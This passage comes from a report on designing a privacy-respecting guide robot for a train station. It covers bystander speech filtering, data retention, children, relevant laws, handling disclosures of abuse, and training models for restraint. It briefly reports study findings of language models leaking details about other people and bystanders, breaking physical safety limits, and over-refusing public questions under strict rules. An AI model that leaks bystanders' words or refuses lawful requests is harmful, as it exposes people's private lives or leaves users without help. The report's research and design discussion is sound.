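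In the station, 980 bystanders a day talk within range. If each makes one remark and the same 3.8% error rate applies, the robot would transcribe about 37 of those remarks a day. The rate could well be higher, because a station has loudspeaker announcements and much more echo than a living room. In the tests, false triggers rose from 2.1% to 7.8% when a television was on.

| Error | What happens to the user | What happens to Ana |
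|---|---|---|
| The robot accepts a remark that wasn't for it | It may interrupt and lose track of the real question | Her words become text, and the robot may answer them aloud |
| The robot rejects a remark that was for it | He has to repeat himself, perhaps more loudly | Nothing, unless he was asking on her behalf |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.82 cut false triggers from the television to 3.4%, but the program missed more genuine requests. A station robot should favor the higher threshold, because a user who gets no answer can try again, while a bystander can't take back a sentence that has gone to a server. The operator should also check who gets ignored. A filter that expects loud, deliberate speech could ignore people with quiet voices or speech impairments, and accept a remark someone makes slowly and loudly to a deaf grandmother.

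False responses affect people even when they reveal nothing private. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) analysed videos of museum visitors with a Pepper robot and of people at home with ChatGPT's voice mode. People adjusted how they talked because anything they said might trigger an unwanted reply. Unlike Ana, most of them were taking part in the encounter, but this is some evidence that a robot that answers too readily can change how people near it talk to each other.

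### Why addressee detection remains difficult

Identifying whom a speaker is addressing gets harder when software must choose among several people. *BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 9,498 utterances from meetings and from conversations recorded with smart glasses. Showing a model where the sound came from raised its accuracy at naming the speaker from 54% to 74%, but at naming the addressee by only about two percentage points. Every method's accuracy at naming the addressee stayed near 50–60%. Speakers looked at the person they were addressing in only 45% of the utterances meant for one person.

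People also find it hard to tell who is being addressed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve people who watched recorded four-person meetings identified the addressee 66.6% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, scored 61.4% on the same utterances. The viewers were not native English speakers, and newer models may do better. A station robot also has an easier task, since it only needs to know whether a remark is meant for it. But these results are a good reason not to rely on gaze alone.

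*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when speech is meant for them, using 40 artificial conversations between two people and an agent in a virtual room. One model replied to 61.9% of the turns that were clearly for the other person. Two others did well on clear turns, but on ambiguous ones they followed the speaker's head direction at least 85% of the time, even when it was misleading. Warning one of these models that head direction could mislead reduced the figure only from 91% to 82%. Following head direction was a reasonable guess, because the words didn't show who was being addressed. But people in a museum often look at a robot while talking about it, and a robot that relied on head direction would answer them.

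Remembering the recent conversation helps a robot a great deal in working out which speech to ignore. In Fukuda and colleagues' test, Gemini's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 38.3% without the earlier conversation. But keeping everyone's words to decide which ones to ignore would defeat the purpose of ignoring them. Kim and colleagues' program avoids this problem. It relies heavily on an eight-second record that contains no words, only scores, whether someone was speaking, and the gaps between utterances.

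If Ana and her brother talk at once, the robot also needs speaker separation, which splits overlapping voices into separate streams so that it can keep his question and drop her remark. Direction alone works badly when two people stand close together. In Lobandi and colleagues' tests, using direction alone matched speech to the right face 59% of the time when speakers were less than 15 degrees apart, compared with 95% for software that tracked their faces and lips. That result comes from only 78 stretches of speech with the faces in view, whereas a robot in a crowd will often see the back of someone's head.

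### Processing on the robot or in the cloud

Some of Ana's speech will get through any filter, so it matters where the robot processes it. All of the processing can happen locally, as it did with a robot called Euclid. Watson, Sobolewska and colleagues ran Euclid's speech recognition, language model and synthetic voice on one laptop with an 8 GB graphics card (*Conversational AI without the Cloud*, 2026). The language model was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Euclid took part in conversations totalling 5,161 turns at four public events, and the team kept anonymised text logs but no audio or video.

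Euclid processed conversations locally, which kept them away from outside companies. But the robot's microphone was always on and sometimes picked up nearby chatter, so its replies could seem directed at the wrong person. Material from one event could also carry over into the next because the software hadn't been reliably reset.

Watson and colleagues have not yet compared Euclid with a cloud version, so it is unclear how much quality it loses by running locally. They report that it gave long, lecture-like answers and started talking when people paused to think. A larger cloud model would probably handle less common languages better, which matters in a station, but it needs an internet connection and a supplier that deletes what it receives. A local system needs encryption and a good lock, because someone could steal the laptop.

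As a compromise, the robots in Osaka could run speech recognition on a local computer while GPT-4.1 wrote the replies. A sensible version for the station would filter and transcribe speech on the robot and send only the user's words to the cloud. If the filter wrongly accepted Ana's sentence, the supplier would receive the text but not her shaky voice. Once a local language model answered travellers' questions well enough, the operator could run that on the robot too.

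### What the robot may remember

Filtering the microphones protects Ana from being overheard, but not from what other people tell the robot about her. Her brother could say to it, "My sister has a scan on Thursday, so which train gets us there by nine?" Because he is a user speaking to the robot, even a perfect addressee detector would accept every word.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* and found five ways an assistant built around one user involves other people. The station examples and safeguards in this table apply their categories to the robot.

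| How other people get drawn in | Example in the station | Useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The robot picks up Ana's remark to her brother | Drop it before transcription |
| Information from a user | Her brother mentions her scan | Use it for his answer, then delete it |
| Shared use | The next traveller asks what the last one wanted | Clear the history between users |
| Shared infrastructure | Several robots use the same database | Keep each encounter separate |
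| Acting for a user | The robot messages staff about the brother's request | Send only what staff need to help |

Chen and colleagues counted 118 examples of risk in these studies. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of them and had only proposed one for another 70, which suggests that an operator can't yet buy a complete solution. The counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they don't show how often these problems occur.

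For the station robot, the following retention rules would be a reasonable start:

- Sound stays in a buffer on the robot for no more than five seconds unless the filter accepts it.
- Speech that wasn't for the robot leaves no transcript or summary.
- A user's conversation ends when that person walks away or someone else takes over, and the software then clears the history and any cached copies. The supplier deletes its copies too.
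- Long-term memory holds facts about the station, such as a broken lift, after staff have checked them. It holds nothing about travellers.
- Fault logs record times, scores and error types. Engineers who need real conversations get them from volunteers.

These rules make the robot slightly worse. Ana's brother has to repeat his question if he comes back ten minutes later, and engineers see fewer of the strange mistakes that happen in a real hall. The rules can also fail without anyone noticing. A program may delete the original sentence but keep a summary that includes the user's sister's illness, or mistake two people in a queue for one and apply the first person's history to the second. Chen and colleagues found that deletion and access controls in shared memory did not always work consistently for different users.

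Deleting a secret is a stronger safeguard than telling a model to keep it. Al-Ratrout and colleagues gave models profiles of two people and had one person ask about the other. In 45% of its answers, one model included a detail that the other person had never mentioned, and another model did so in 26%. Not all of these details were private. For questions about unmentioned details, telling the first model to use only what people had said aloud cut its disclosure rate from 47.5% to 24.4%. A stricter instruction cut the rate to 8.8%, but the model then refused many questions whose answers were already public.

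*Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) found a similar weakness in audio language models, which leaked substantial amounts of bystanders' speech. If Ana's sentence is no longer in the history, the robot can't repeat it to the next traveller, however he asks.

### When the robot gives the user away

A robot can also reveal private information through its own speech. If a traveller quietly asks how to get to the cancer clinic and the robot replies at full volume, "The cancer clinic is two stops away on tram 4," everyone in the queue can hear why he is travelling. Controlling what the robot's microphones pick up doesn't prevent this.

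*For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) tested a way to avoid this. Forty adults took a short Japanese lesson from a robot tutor. Partway through, a member of the research team came in, sat about two metres away and pretended to be busy writing. The robot then criticised the learner's pronunciation and handwriting with scripted insults unrelated to their performance, including "I didn't know that Japanese pronunciation could be butchered like that."

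For half the participants, the robot said this aloud. For the other half, it looked around for the bystander, turned its body and screen away from that person, asked for the learner's attention and showed the same words silently. Participants then rated the robot and their own embarrassment on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Criticism aloud | Criticism shown silently |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's awareness of privacy | 3.36 | 5.84 |
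| Robot's social competence | 3.53 | 4.85 |
| Participant's embarrassment | 3.85 | 2.75 |

The differences in privacy awareness and social competence were statistically significant, but the difference in embarrassment was not. A study of this size could reliably detect only large effects. The insults themselves upset some participants, and turning a screen doesn't change that. The researchers assigned people alternately instead of randomly, and they didn't measure what the bystander could hear or read. The experiment therefore shows that people thought the robot was more considerate, but not how much privacy it gave them.

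The robot compared images of faces and bodies to tell the learner from the bystander. It did this locally and cleared the learner's profile afterwards, but scanning faces in a station would be a poor way to protect privacy. A station robot can instead assume that someone is always nearby. It should show anything about health, money or a person's address on a small screen that is hard to read from the side, and say aloud only "Tram 4, two stops." Turning away is less useful in a crowd because there may be someone on the other side. A blind traveller can't read the screen, so the robot should offer a handset or suggest a quieter place.

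### Overheard emergencies

A robot that deletes most of what it overhears will sometimes delete words that could have saved someone. Chen and colleagues found no recorded response to the problems that safety-sensitive speech raises for voice assistants, so a rule for the station has to be justified mainly by argument.

If the robot could catch a man saying that he is about to stab someone, and security could stop him, Ana's loss of privacy would seem minor by comparison. A passenger on a bench who heard the threat and did nothing would deserve blame. But nobody expects that passenger to eavesdrop on every conversation in case one contains a threat. His duty to help covers only what he happens to notice.

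Searching for threats would also work badly. The 980 remarks a day add up to about 358,000 a year. Suppose one of them is a real threat, and a detector has a 90% chance of catching it but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would get nearly 3,600 false alarms a year, about ten a day, and might still miss the real threat. Many false alarms would involve people who said "I'll kill him" out of annoyance, and the police might question some of them.

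A shout of "Help!" is addressed to anyone who can hear it, including the robot, so responding to it isn't eavesdropping. A quiet "my chest hurts" is usually meant for a companion, who already knows and can call for help. Threats are harder because the person in danger may not know about them. This is the best argument for acting on a threat that the robot has already transcribed by mistake.

A workable rule is that the robot doesn't search private conversations for danger, but it answers calls for help and gets a person if it comes across an immediate risk to someone's life or safety.

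| What the robot picks up | What it does |
|---|---|
| A scream or a shout of "Help!" | Asks aloud whether someone needs help and alerts staff |
| "My chest hurts", said quietly to a companion | Normally deletes it unheard, but alerts staff if the filter has accepted it by mistake |
| "I'll kill him", in a story about lost tickets | Deletes it |
| A specific threat of immediate violence, accepted by mistake | Silently alerts staff, saves the few seconds in the buffer and doesn't confront anyone |
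| A man telling his wife that they are lost | Ignores the words, but may show "Directions?" if they stop and look around |
| A man alone who seems confused and is walking towards the tracks | Speaks to him and alerts staff, whatever he has said |

To catch shouts for help, a small program on the robot has to check all the sound in the buffer for screams and the word for "help" in the main local languages. The program should output only an alert with a time and place, and the sign at the entrance should mention this checking. A staff member decides whether to call an ambulance or the police. If they find nothing wrong, they delete any saved sound the same day.

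The exception for threats has to stay narrow. Once a robot reports threats, somebody will probably suggest that it also report theft, fare dodging or people who may be in the country illegally, and the operator should refuse. The operator should also count the alerts and how many were real. If nearly all of them are false, staff will start to ignore alerts, including real ones.

A real drawback of this rule is that the robot won't help a woman who whispers to a friend that she is afraid of the man waiting by the door. The robot's screen could have a button that silently calls staff, but she would have to know about it and be able to reach it without the man noticing.

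## Children

On another day, Ana's brother crosses the station hall with his six-year-old daughter, Zosia. She sees the robot and runs to it at three metres a second, covering the last six metres in two seconds. The robot waits that long before making even a silent offer. When she is six metres from the robot, her father is five metres behind her, walking at 1.3 metres a second with a suitcase, so he arrives more than six seconds after she does. By then she may have told the robot her name, her age and where they are going.

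Zosia can't give valid consent to a recording. Her father could perhaps give it for her, but he is a bystander too. She is less able than an adult to judge what the machine is, and she may take it for a friend or a grown-up she has to obey.

### How children treat robots

Some children at a Japanese shopping mall insulted a robot, kept blocking its path, and sometimes kicked or punched it. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) presents a statistical model of when this happens. The robot estimated the risk of abuse from how long people had been interacting with it, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, it moved towards adults, and this reduced the abuse.

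The planner protected the robot, and it may also have brought some of the children back under adult supervision. But the nearest tall person could be a stranger to the children who doesn't want to deal with the robot. A station robot should go to the staffed information desk instead.

Over 13 days, researchers also obtained usable interviews from 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously mistreated a robot in a mall. Most thought of the robot as human-like, and had mistreated it because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed doing it. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing. The interviews covered only children who had behaved badly, so they don't show how common such mistreatment is. But they suggest that a robot that cries "Ouch!" may encourage a curious child to hit it again. A dull response worked better for a robot tortoise, which pulled its head and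 legs into its shell and stopped interacting for a while. This reduced the abuse without driving the children away.

Believing that a robot has a mind can lead children to be friendly to it, and it leads some to hit it. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot that hidden researchers controlled. An adult then put the robot in a closet while it objected. In interviews afterwards, most children said it had feelings, could be a friend, and could be trusted with secrets.

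Children may defer to robots. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues asked people to compare the lengths of lines while three small robots sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Children aged seven to nine were right 87% of the time when alone and 75% with the robots present, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. The robots had no such effect on adults. A child who doubts an easy visual judgement because of a robot would probably also believe a robot at a train station that sent her to the wrong platform.

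Some evidence suggests that children tell robots things they keep from other people. Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues (*Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?*, 2022) had a small humanoid ask 28 children aged 8 to 13 about their wellbeing. Children who might have had problems gave more negative answers to the robot than on a questionnaire. The sessions were long and private, and a child in a noisy hall may say much less, but an operator should expect some children to confide in the robot.

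Studies of children with language-model devices are still small. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, gave three talking toys to eight children aged 6 to 11 in two sessions. The children tried treating the toys as peers, authorities or companions. When the conversation broke down, as it often did, they tested and provoked the toys, and their play became increasingly adversarial. All eight belonged to a design group with trained adult helpers, so the study can't show how unsupervised children would behave. It does suggest that children will treat a robot more roughly if it keeps misunderstanding them.

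Misunderstandings are likely, because speech recognisers generally do worse with young children than with adults. Delays also cause trouble. *ELLA* (2026) describes early tests of a storytelling robot that took about ten seconds to reply. Children talked over it or lost interest, and several called it "scary". They often answered a caregiver or researcher instead. The designers then changed its appearance and let children touch and decorate it before they began, which a station robot won't have time for. *Introducing M* (2026) reports that ten families had ELLA at home for a week, but a child's behaviour at home is a poor guide to how she will react in a crowd.

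A robot can avoid some of these failures by not relying on speech. At a daycare centre in Lübeck, the humanoid robot Pepper met groups of about six to ten children and showed yes and no buttons on its tablet after each question (*Yeah, I Can Play That*, 2026). Buttons would also suit a station robot, and they don't require recording a child's voice.

What the robot tells children also needs checking. According to GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026), the US PIRG Education Fund tested seven chatbot toys, and in some exchanges the toys discussed sexual topics inappropriately or gave advice about dangerous household items. The testers were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often a child would encounter one. But these toys were made for children, and a general-purpose guide robot may have fewer safeguards.

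### Children's data and the law

The US federal rule on children's online privacy, COPPA, protects children under 13. An online service must get a parent's verified consent before collecting a child's personal information if it targets children or its operator actually knows that the user is a child. A robot that sends speech to a server probably counts as an online service. The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025, and companies had to comply with most of the changes by 22 April 2026. The amendments added voiceprints and face templates to the definition of personal information, banned indefinite storage, and generally required separate parental consent for disclosure to third parties.

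The amended rule also has an exception that suits a guide robot. An operator may collect a recording of a child's voice without asking a parent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request, does not disclose it, and deletes it immediately afterwards. The exception covers only the voice, so if the robot also saves a picture of Zosia when she asks where the toilets are, the operator needs her father's consent. Approved ways to verify a parent include checking an identity document or charging a payment card.

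When a company offers an online service directly to a child under 16 and relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent to give or authorise that consent. Countries may lower the age to 13, but Poland has not. The rule will rarely matter in the hall, because the operator would normally rely on legitimate interests, and a machine standing in front of a child may not count as an "online service". The legitimate interests test gives particular weight to children's rights, so storing Zosia's voice to improve the product is even harder to justify than storing Ana's. Information meant for children must also be in language they can understand, which for a six-year-old means a picture or a spoken sentence.

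Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the children's code, covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including connected toys and devices. Under the code, privacy settings should be high by default, and makers of connected devices should avoid collecting data passively. Companies can either establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risks or apply the code's protections to all users.

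New York's new chatbot law, which the governor signed on 28 October (*New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots*, 2026), will apply from 1 January 2027. The bill (New York State Senate, 2026) covers any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in writing or sound, so it would apply to a talking robot in a New York station. The operator may not provide certain "unsafe" features unless it has established that the user is an adult. These include suggesting that the machine has human emotions, offering personal opinions, flattering the user, asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and using personal matters from an earlier session. Customer-service systems are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a guide robot that can also discuss dinosaurs would not be exempt.

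A user can establish that she is a minor by saying so, but an adult has to prove his age in some other way. The law firm Fox Rothschild concludes that the law effectively shifts the burden towards checking ages. Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version because it would impose age checks on all users. That objection is serious for a company whose product depends on the restricted features, but a station operator can leave them out for everyone because passengers don't need features such as flattery to find their platform.

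Two states have also banned chatbot toys for a few years. New York's ban starts on 22 February 2027 and covers toys for children aged 12 or under, while California's covers toys for children under 16 and runs until 2031. California's *SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines a toy as a product designed, marketed or manufactured for children's play, so the ban does not cover a guide robot even if children play with it. The state's definition of a companion chatbot also excludes bots used only for customer service. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a wider package that includes limits on chatbot sessions, but these would do little for a child who talks to a robot for 30 seconds.

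| Law | Whom it protects | Does it reach a station robot? |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Under 13 | Probably, once the operator knows a user is a child |
| GDPR rule on parental consent | Under 16 in Poland, under 13 to 16 elsewhere in the EU | Only if the operator relies on consent |
| UK children's code | Under 18 | Only if the robot counts as an online service |
| New York chatbot law | Under 18 | Yes, if it can talk about more than its job |
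| New York and California toy bans | 12 or under in New York, under 16 in California | No |

Most of these rules were written for cases where a child is using a service or a parent has bought a product. If Zosia walks past the robot while telling her father about a boy who bullies her, she is not using anything. Only the general part of the GDPR clearly protects her in that case, and in an American station she would depend on the same eavesdropping laws as an adult.

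### Judging everyone's age

To treat children differently, a robot has to work out who is a child, which means examining adults too. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST tested six programs that estimate age from a photograph. On a set of visa photos, the average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 in a test ten years earlier, and errors were almost always larger for female faces. The best programs have probably improved since. But visa photos show a still face in good light, whereas a robot would have to estimate Zosia's age while she is running. Even a two-year error would make it hard to apply legal limits at 13, 16 and 18.

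Suppose 400 of the 5,000 people who pass the robot each day are under 13, and the software recognises 95% of them and mistakes 5% of everyone else for children. Each day it would correctly flag 380 children, miss 20 and wrongly flag 230 people aged 13 or over. It would also have to analyse the faces of all 4,600 people who aren't children. The operator would probably have to inform them all under the EU's AI Act, which requires notice when systems use biometric data to sort people into categories such as age. Analysing voices instead would mean processing speech that the robot should be deleting.

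It is much simpler to treat everyone as if they might be a child. The robot forgets each user when the conversation ends, doesn't pretend to have feelings, doesn't try to prolong the conversation, and doesn't bring up sex or violence. Most of this is already good practice with adults, so they lose little.

Adults could lose a lot, however, if the operator takes "safe for children" to mean avoiding every adult subject. A man looking for an HIV clinic or a woman looking for a shelter needs an address, and a robot that refuses because either might be ten years old would fail them badly. The robot should give plain directions to any lawful service, whoever asks. Learning where a clinic is does not harm a ten-year-old. The operator can leave sales of age-restricted items, such as lottery tickets, to a person at a counter.

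Treating everyone the same also serves children badly. A five-year-old standing alone in the hall may be lost, while an adult there usually wants to be left in peace. The robot can use height to tell them apart, because a laser scanner can measure it without analysing a face. But height is a crude guide to age. The average ten-year-old is about 1.4 metres tall, as are some adults, and a wheelchair user may appear shorter. The operator should therefore use height only where a mistake does no harm, for example to make the robot slow down and leave more room. The operator shouldn't use it to choose a childish voice, which would insult a short adult.

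### A child alone, with an adult or in a group

Some rules apply whenever children may be near. The robot doesn't call itself a friend, and doesn't ask for a child's name, age, school or address. It doesn't touch children or ask for a hug. If a child comes close enough for the robot to fall on her, it stops moving and keeps its arms still. It never asks a child to follow it, because somebody may be controlling it remotely, as police suspected in the Cologne case.

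When a child who is with an adult asks a robot a question, the robot should answer briefly and turn its screen so that both can read it. If the child replies to the adult instead of the robot, the robot should wait for the adult to respond. It should end the conversation if the adult refuses, even if the child keeps talking, and also if the child refuses. Parents sometimes push a frightened child towards a robot for a photograph, and the robot should then withdraw as it would from anyone who refused.

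The robot shouldn't approach a child or call staff just because she is alone, since she may be a twelve-year-old on her usual way home from school. It should answer if she asks something. It should alert staff if she says she is lost, if she is crying, or if a very small child has had no adult within a few metres for about a minute. It should then stay where it is and say, "Someone who works here is coming to help." It should ask "Do you need help?" rather than "Are you sad?", which would be an unprompted question about her feelings under the New York law and might be harder for her to answer. It shouldn't announce a lost child over its loudspeaker, because any adult in the hall could then claim to be her parent. Staff should check the adult's identity before letting her leave with them.

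The robot stops moving as soon as a group of children surrounds it. It takes one question at a time and offers buttons if several children are shouting. If they hit or block it, it says "I'm stopping now" once and then goes still and silent for about 15 seconds. It doesn't cry out or scold them. If they carry on, it calls staff, and it moves slowly to the information desk only when the way is completely clear. A teacher can decide whether a school class uses the robot, but a pupil who hangs back should be free not to take part.

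### A child who discloses harm

A nine-year-old might ask a robot which train goes to her grandmother's town, then add that she wants to stay there because her stepfather hits her when he drinks. Children often disclose harm in passing like this, and they may take it back a moment later.

Chatbots respond badly when children disclose harm. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) used research on how children disclose harm to write five messages in a child's voice, and sent each to six public chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 replies contained the open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when the child reported that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. None responded adequately when the child mentioned harm to herself while asking for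 help with homework. Three accepted the retraction when the child described violence and then took it back. These counts are rough, because each situation was tested with only one typed message and Egal and Taskin were the only judges. Newer models may do better.

Egal and Taskin blame the categories that safety systems use. Of the 144 categories they could classify from 17 safety systems and benchmarks, 104 concerned what the model produces and none concerned harm that another person has done to the user. An ordinary filter might block a child's message because it mentions abuse, so the operator has to plan for disclosures separately.

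An open question such as "What happened?" is right for a trained adult in a quiet room. In a station hall, the child would have to answer in front of a queue, and her stepfather might be standing in it. The robot should get a suitable person there without drawing attention to her:

1. It says quietly, "Thank you for telling me. Someone who works here can help you." It doesn't ask for details, question her account or promise to keep a secret.
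2. It silently alerts a staff member with child-protection training and sends that person the child's exact words.
3. It answers her question about the train, so that anyone watching sees a normal conversation. It shows nothing about the disclosure on its screen and doesn't tell the adult who is with her.
4. The staff member finds an ordinary reason to speak to her, apart from that adult if possible, and decides whether to contact the police or child-protection services. If she seems to be in immediate danger, staff call the police at once.
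5. The operator keeps her words and the robot's replies in a separate record that only the trained staff can open, and deletes it when they no longer need it.

If she says she was joking, the alert stands. The robot follows the same steps if she was talking to a friend and the filter accepted her words by mistake.

False alarms are a real objection. Children often complain about their parents, and Egal and Taskin warn that a sensitive detector would send thousands of ordinary complaints to services that already receive too many referrals. Suppose 20 children a day talk to the robot, or 7,300 a year, and one in 500 discloses real harm. A detector that catches 90% of these disclosures and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations would produce about 13 real alerts and 146 false ones a year. Those alerts would be a terrible basis for automatic reports to the authorities, but they seem an acceptable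 reason for a trained employee to have a friendly word with a child about three times a week.

A child may also decide not to tell the robot anything, especially with her stepfather beside her. The robot's idle screen can always show 116 111, the Polish helpline for children and young people, so she can call later.

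## Training a model to hold back and withdraw

Ordinary software can exactly enforce some of the rules about how the robot should treat Zosia, Ana and everyone else in the hall. Other rules depend on working out what a person wants, which takes a language model, and the operator or its supplier has to train that model to hold back.

### Fixed rules and judgement

A rule that a sensor or clock can check belongs in a separate, ordinary program, which can enforce it whatever the language model produces. Examples are the robot's minimum distance and top speed, the state of its microphones, the deletion of sound after five seconds, and the ban on approaching someone again after a refusal.

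Recognising that someone is reluctant to talk takes judgement, because signs such as short answers are ambiguous. Choosing what to say when ending a conversation also takes judgement. "Have a good trip" suits most people, but not a woman who has just learned from the robot that she missed the last train to a funeral.

The safest way to combine the two is to let the model make the robot more cautious but never less cautious. The model may end a conversation early or keep the robot three metres away instead of two, but it can't switch on a microphone or reduce the minimum distance.

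Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the documentation for a model that controls robot arms, similarly recommends leaving balance, force and collision-free movement to low-level controllers and adding hardware-specific safety mechanisms. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also describes layers of safety, from respectful dialogue down to collision avoidance.

There is good reason not to trust a language model to keep a robot within physical limits. *ARC* (2026) cites a test in which every leading model, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the limits at least 30% of the time when it had to consider a robot's body, physics and images together. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced the test, reports that further training improved compliance, but not enough to meet industrial safety standards. Newer models probably do better, but a robot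 that kept its distance in 99% of encounters would still come too close to 49 of the 4,900 bystanders each day.

### Why a prompt is not enough

The easiest way to influence a model's judgement is to add a sentence to its prompt, such as "Don't speak to people who are talking to each other." Models follow such instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models simple rules about style and format, then continued each conversation for 50 turns. With one rule, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when three rules were added one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% in the easier tests and 40% in the hardest.

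Voice models have the same weakness. In *IHBench* (2026), 24 of 26 audio model configurations got worse at their tasks as conversations lengthened. The exceptions were GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5.

Most conversations in the station last about 30 seconds, so this decline matters mainly if the software keeps one long history all day. Clearing the history between users, which the operator should do anyway for privacy, also keeps the decline from building up across conversations. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%, according to *Instruction Capacity* (2026).

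A prompt can also fail immediately. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) told the small model Llama-3.1-8B to exercise restraint in group conversations and stay silent when people didn't need its help. The model spoke at 73% of the moments when it should have been silent.

### Four kinds of training data

Training changes the model itself, so its restraint depends less on instructions in the prompt. The main methods differ in what the model learns from and in who decides what counts as good conduct.

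| Method | An example for the station | Who labels it |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | A draft reply to Ana, checked against "Leave private conversations alone" | People approve the principles, and a model usually applies them |
| Supervised examples | A recording of Ana and her brother talking, with silence as the correct response | Annotators or another model |
| Preference comparisons | Two versions of the robot leaving the same person | Ideally, people who have been in that person's position |
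| Reinforcement learning in a simulated crowd | Thousands of simulated trips across the hall, each with a score | A formula written by the designers |

Written principles can come from examples of things going wrong. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, started with ordinary photographs from homes and offices. A model proposed a risky change to each scene, such as adding a small child, and an image generator edited the photograph to match. The same model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. In one example, a child curiously watches a robot at a public recycling bin, and the instruction is to ignore the child and crush the trash.

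People supplied 1,140 labels for the test questions and none for the 2.9 million training instructions. With the best set of generated rules, the model's judgements matched the test labels 84.3% of the time. Automatically revising one set of rules raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

These rules go at the start of the prompt, so they share the weaknesses of other prompt instructions. A developer can also use principles in training, by having a model criticise and rewrite its own answers and then teaching it to prefer the rewritten ones. Either way, a station owner or a passenger group can read the principles and object to them, which would be hard with a million training examples. But a robot can't work out from "respect people's wish to be left alone" whether a man who has slowed down wants help.

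*When2Speak* uses supervised examples to teach models when to speak in a group conversation. Language models generated 16,000 conversations among two to six people and an AI assistant, starting from questions on Yahoo Answers. Nama and colleagues split these into 216,799 examples, each with up to eight recent messages and a label for whether the assistant should speak next. They trained several models on these examples, then trained Llama-3.1-8B further with rewards and penalties.

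| Llama-3.1-8B | Spoke when it should have been silent | Was silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| With a prompt only | 73.1% | 12.8% |
| After supervised training | 4.4% | 52.1% |
| After further training with rewards | 22.7% | 18.6% |

Suppose these error rates applied to the 980 bystanders who talk within range each day, and each made one remark. The robot would interrupt about 716 of them when given only a prompt, 43 after supervised training and 222 after the further training. Supervised training alone is clearly best for bystanders, even though the model then missed half its chances to contribute.

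The labels are a bigger problem than the error rates. In 86% of the cases where the assistant was supposed to speak, nobody had addressed it. It might correct a fact or sum up a discussion, which is reasonable when the group has accepted it as a partner, but Ana and her brother haven't. If they get a date wrong while talking about her scan, the assistant should stay silent, so the operator would have to relabel many of these examples before using them.

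### Selective hearing

In December 2025, *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* introduced SH-Bench, a test and training set that is the most relevant training experiment for overheard speech. SH-Bench tests whether an audio language model can answer questions about a main speaker without revealing anything a bystander said.

The test uses 200 recordings of one to four minutes. For half of them, 100 paid volunteers read scripts in pairs, set in a coffee shop, a gym, a shared living area, public transport or a waiting room. The main speaker talked at length, while the bystander occasionally said something unrelated and often sensitive, such as a remark about health. GPT-4o wrote the scripts, so the sensitive details were fictional. For the other half, the researchers took two or three minutes of one person talking in a real meeting, inserted 20 to 50 seconds of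 another person speaking 10 decibels more quietly, and added a room echo.

Each recording comes with five multiple-choice questions about the main speaker and five about the bystander. One of the five options is always some wording of "I don't know". In general mode, the model should answer every question. In selective mode, the prompt describes the main speaker and tells the model to ignore everyone else, so "I don't know" becomes the right answer to every question about the bystander.

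This produces four accuracy figures: for the main speaker (M) and the bystander (B), each in general (g) and selective (s) mode. The combined score, Selective Efficacy, is their harmonic mean:

SE = 4 / (1/Mg + 1/Ms + 1/Bg + 1/Bs)

A harmonic mean drops sharply if any one figure is low, so a model that protects every bystander by always answering "I don't know" would score poorly.

| Model | Mg | Ms | Bg | Bs | SE |
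|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3 | 97.0 | 65.5 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 72.3 | 84.4 | 43.2 | 44.5 | 56.1 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 96.9 | 96.3 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.4 |
| Llama-Omni2 14B | 95.7 | 32.9 | 15.3 | 87.0 | 34.0 |
| Voice separation, transcription and GPT-4o | 96.7 | 97.2 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni 7B | 96.0 | 95.5 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 63.9 |
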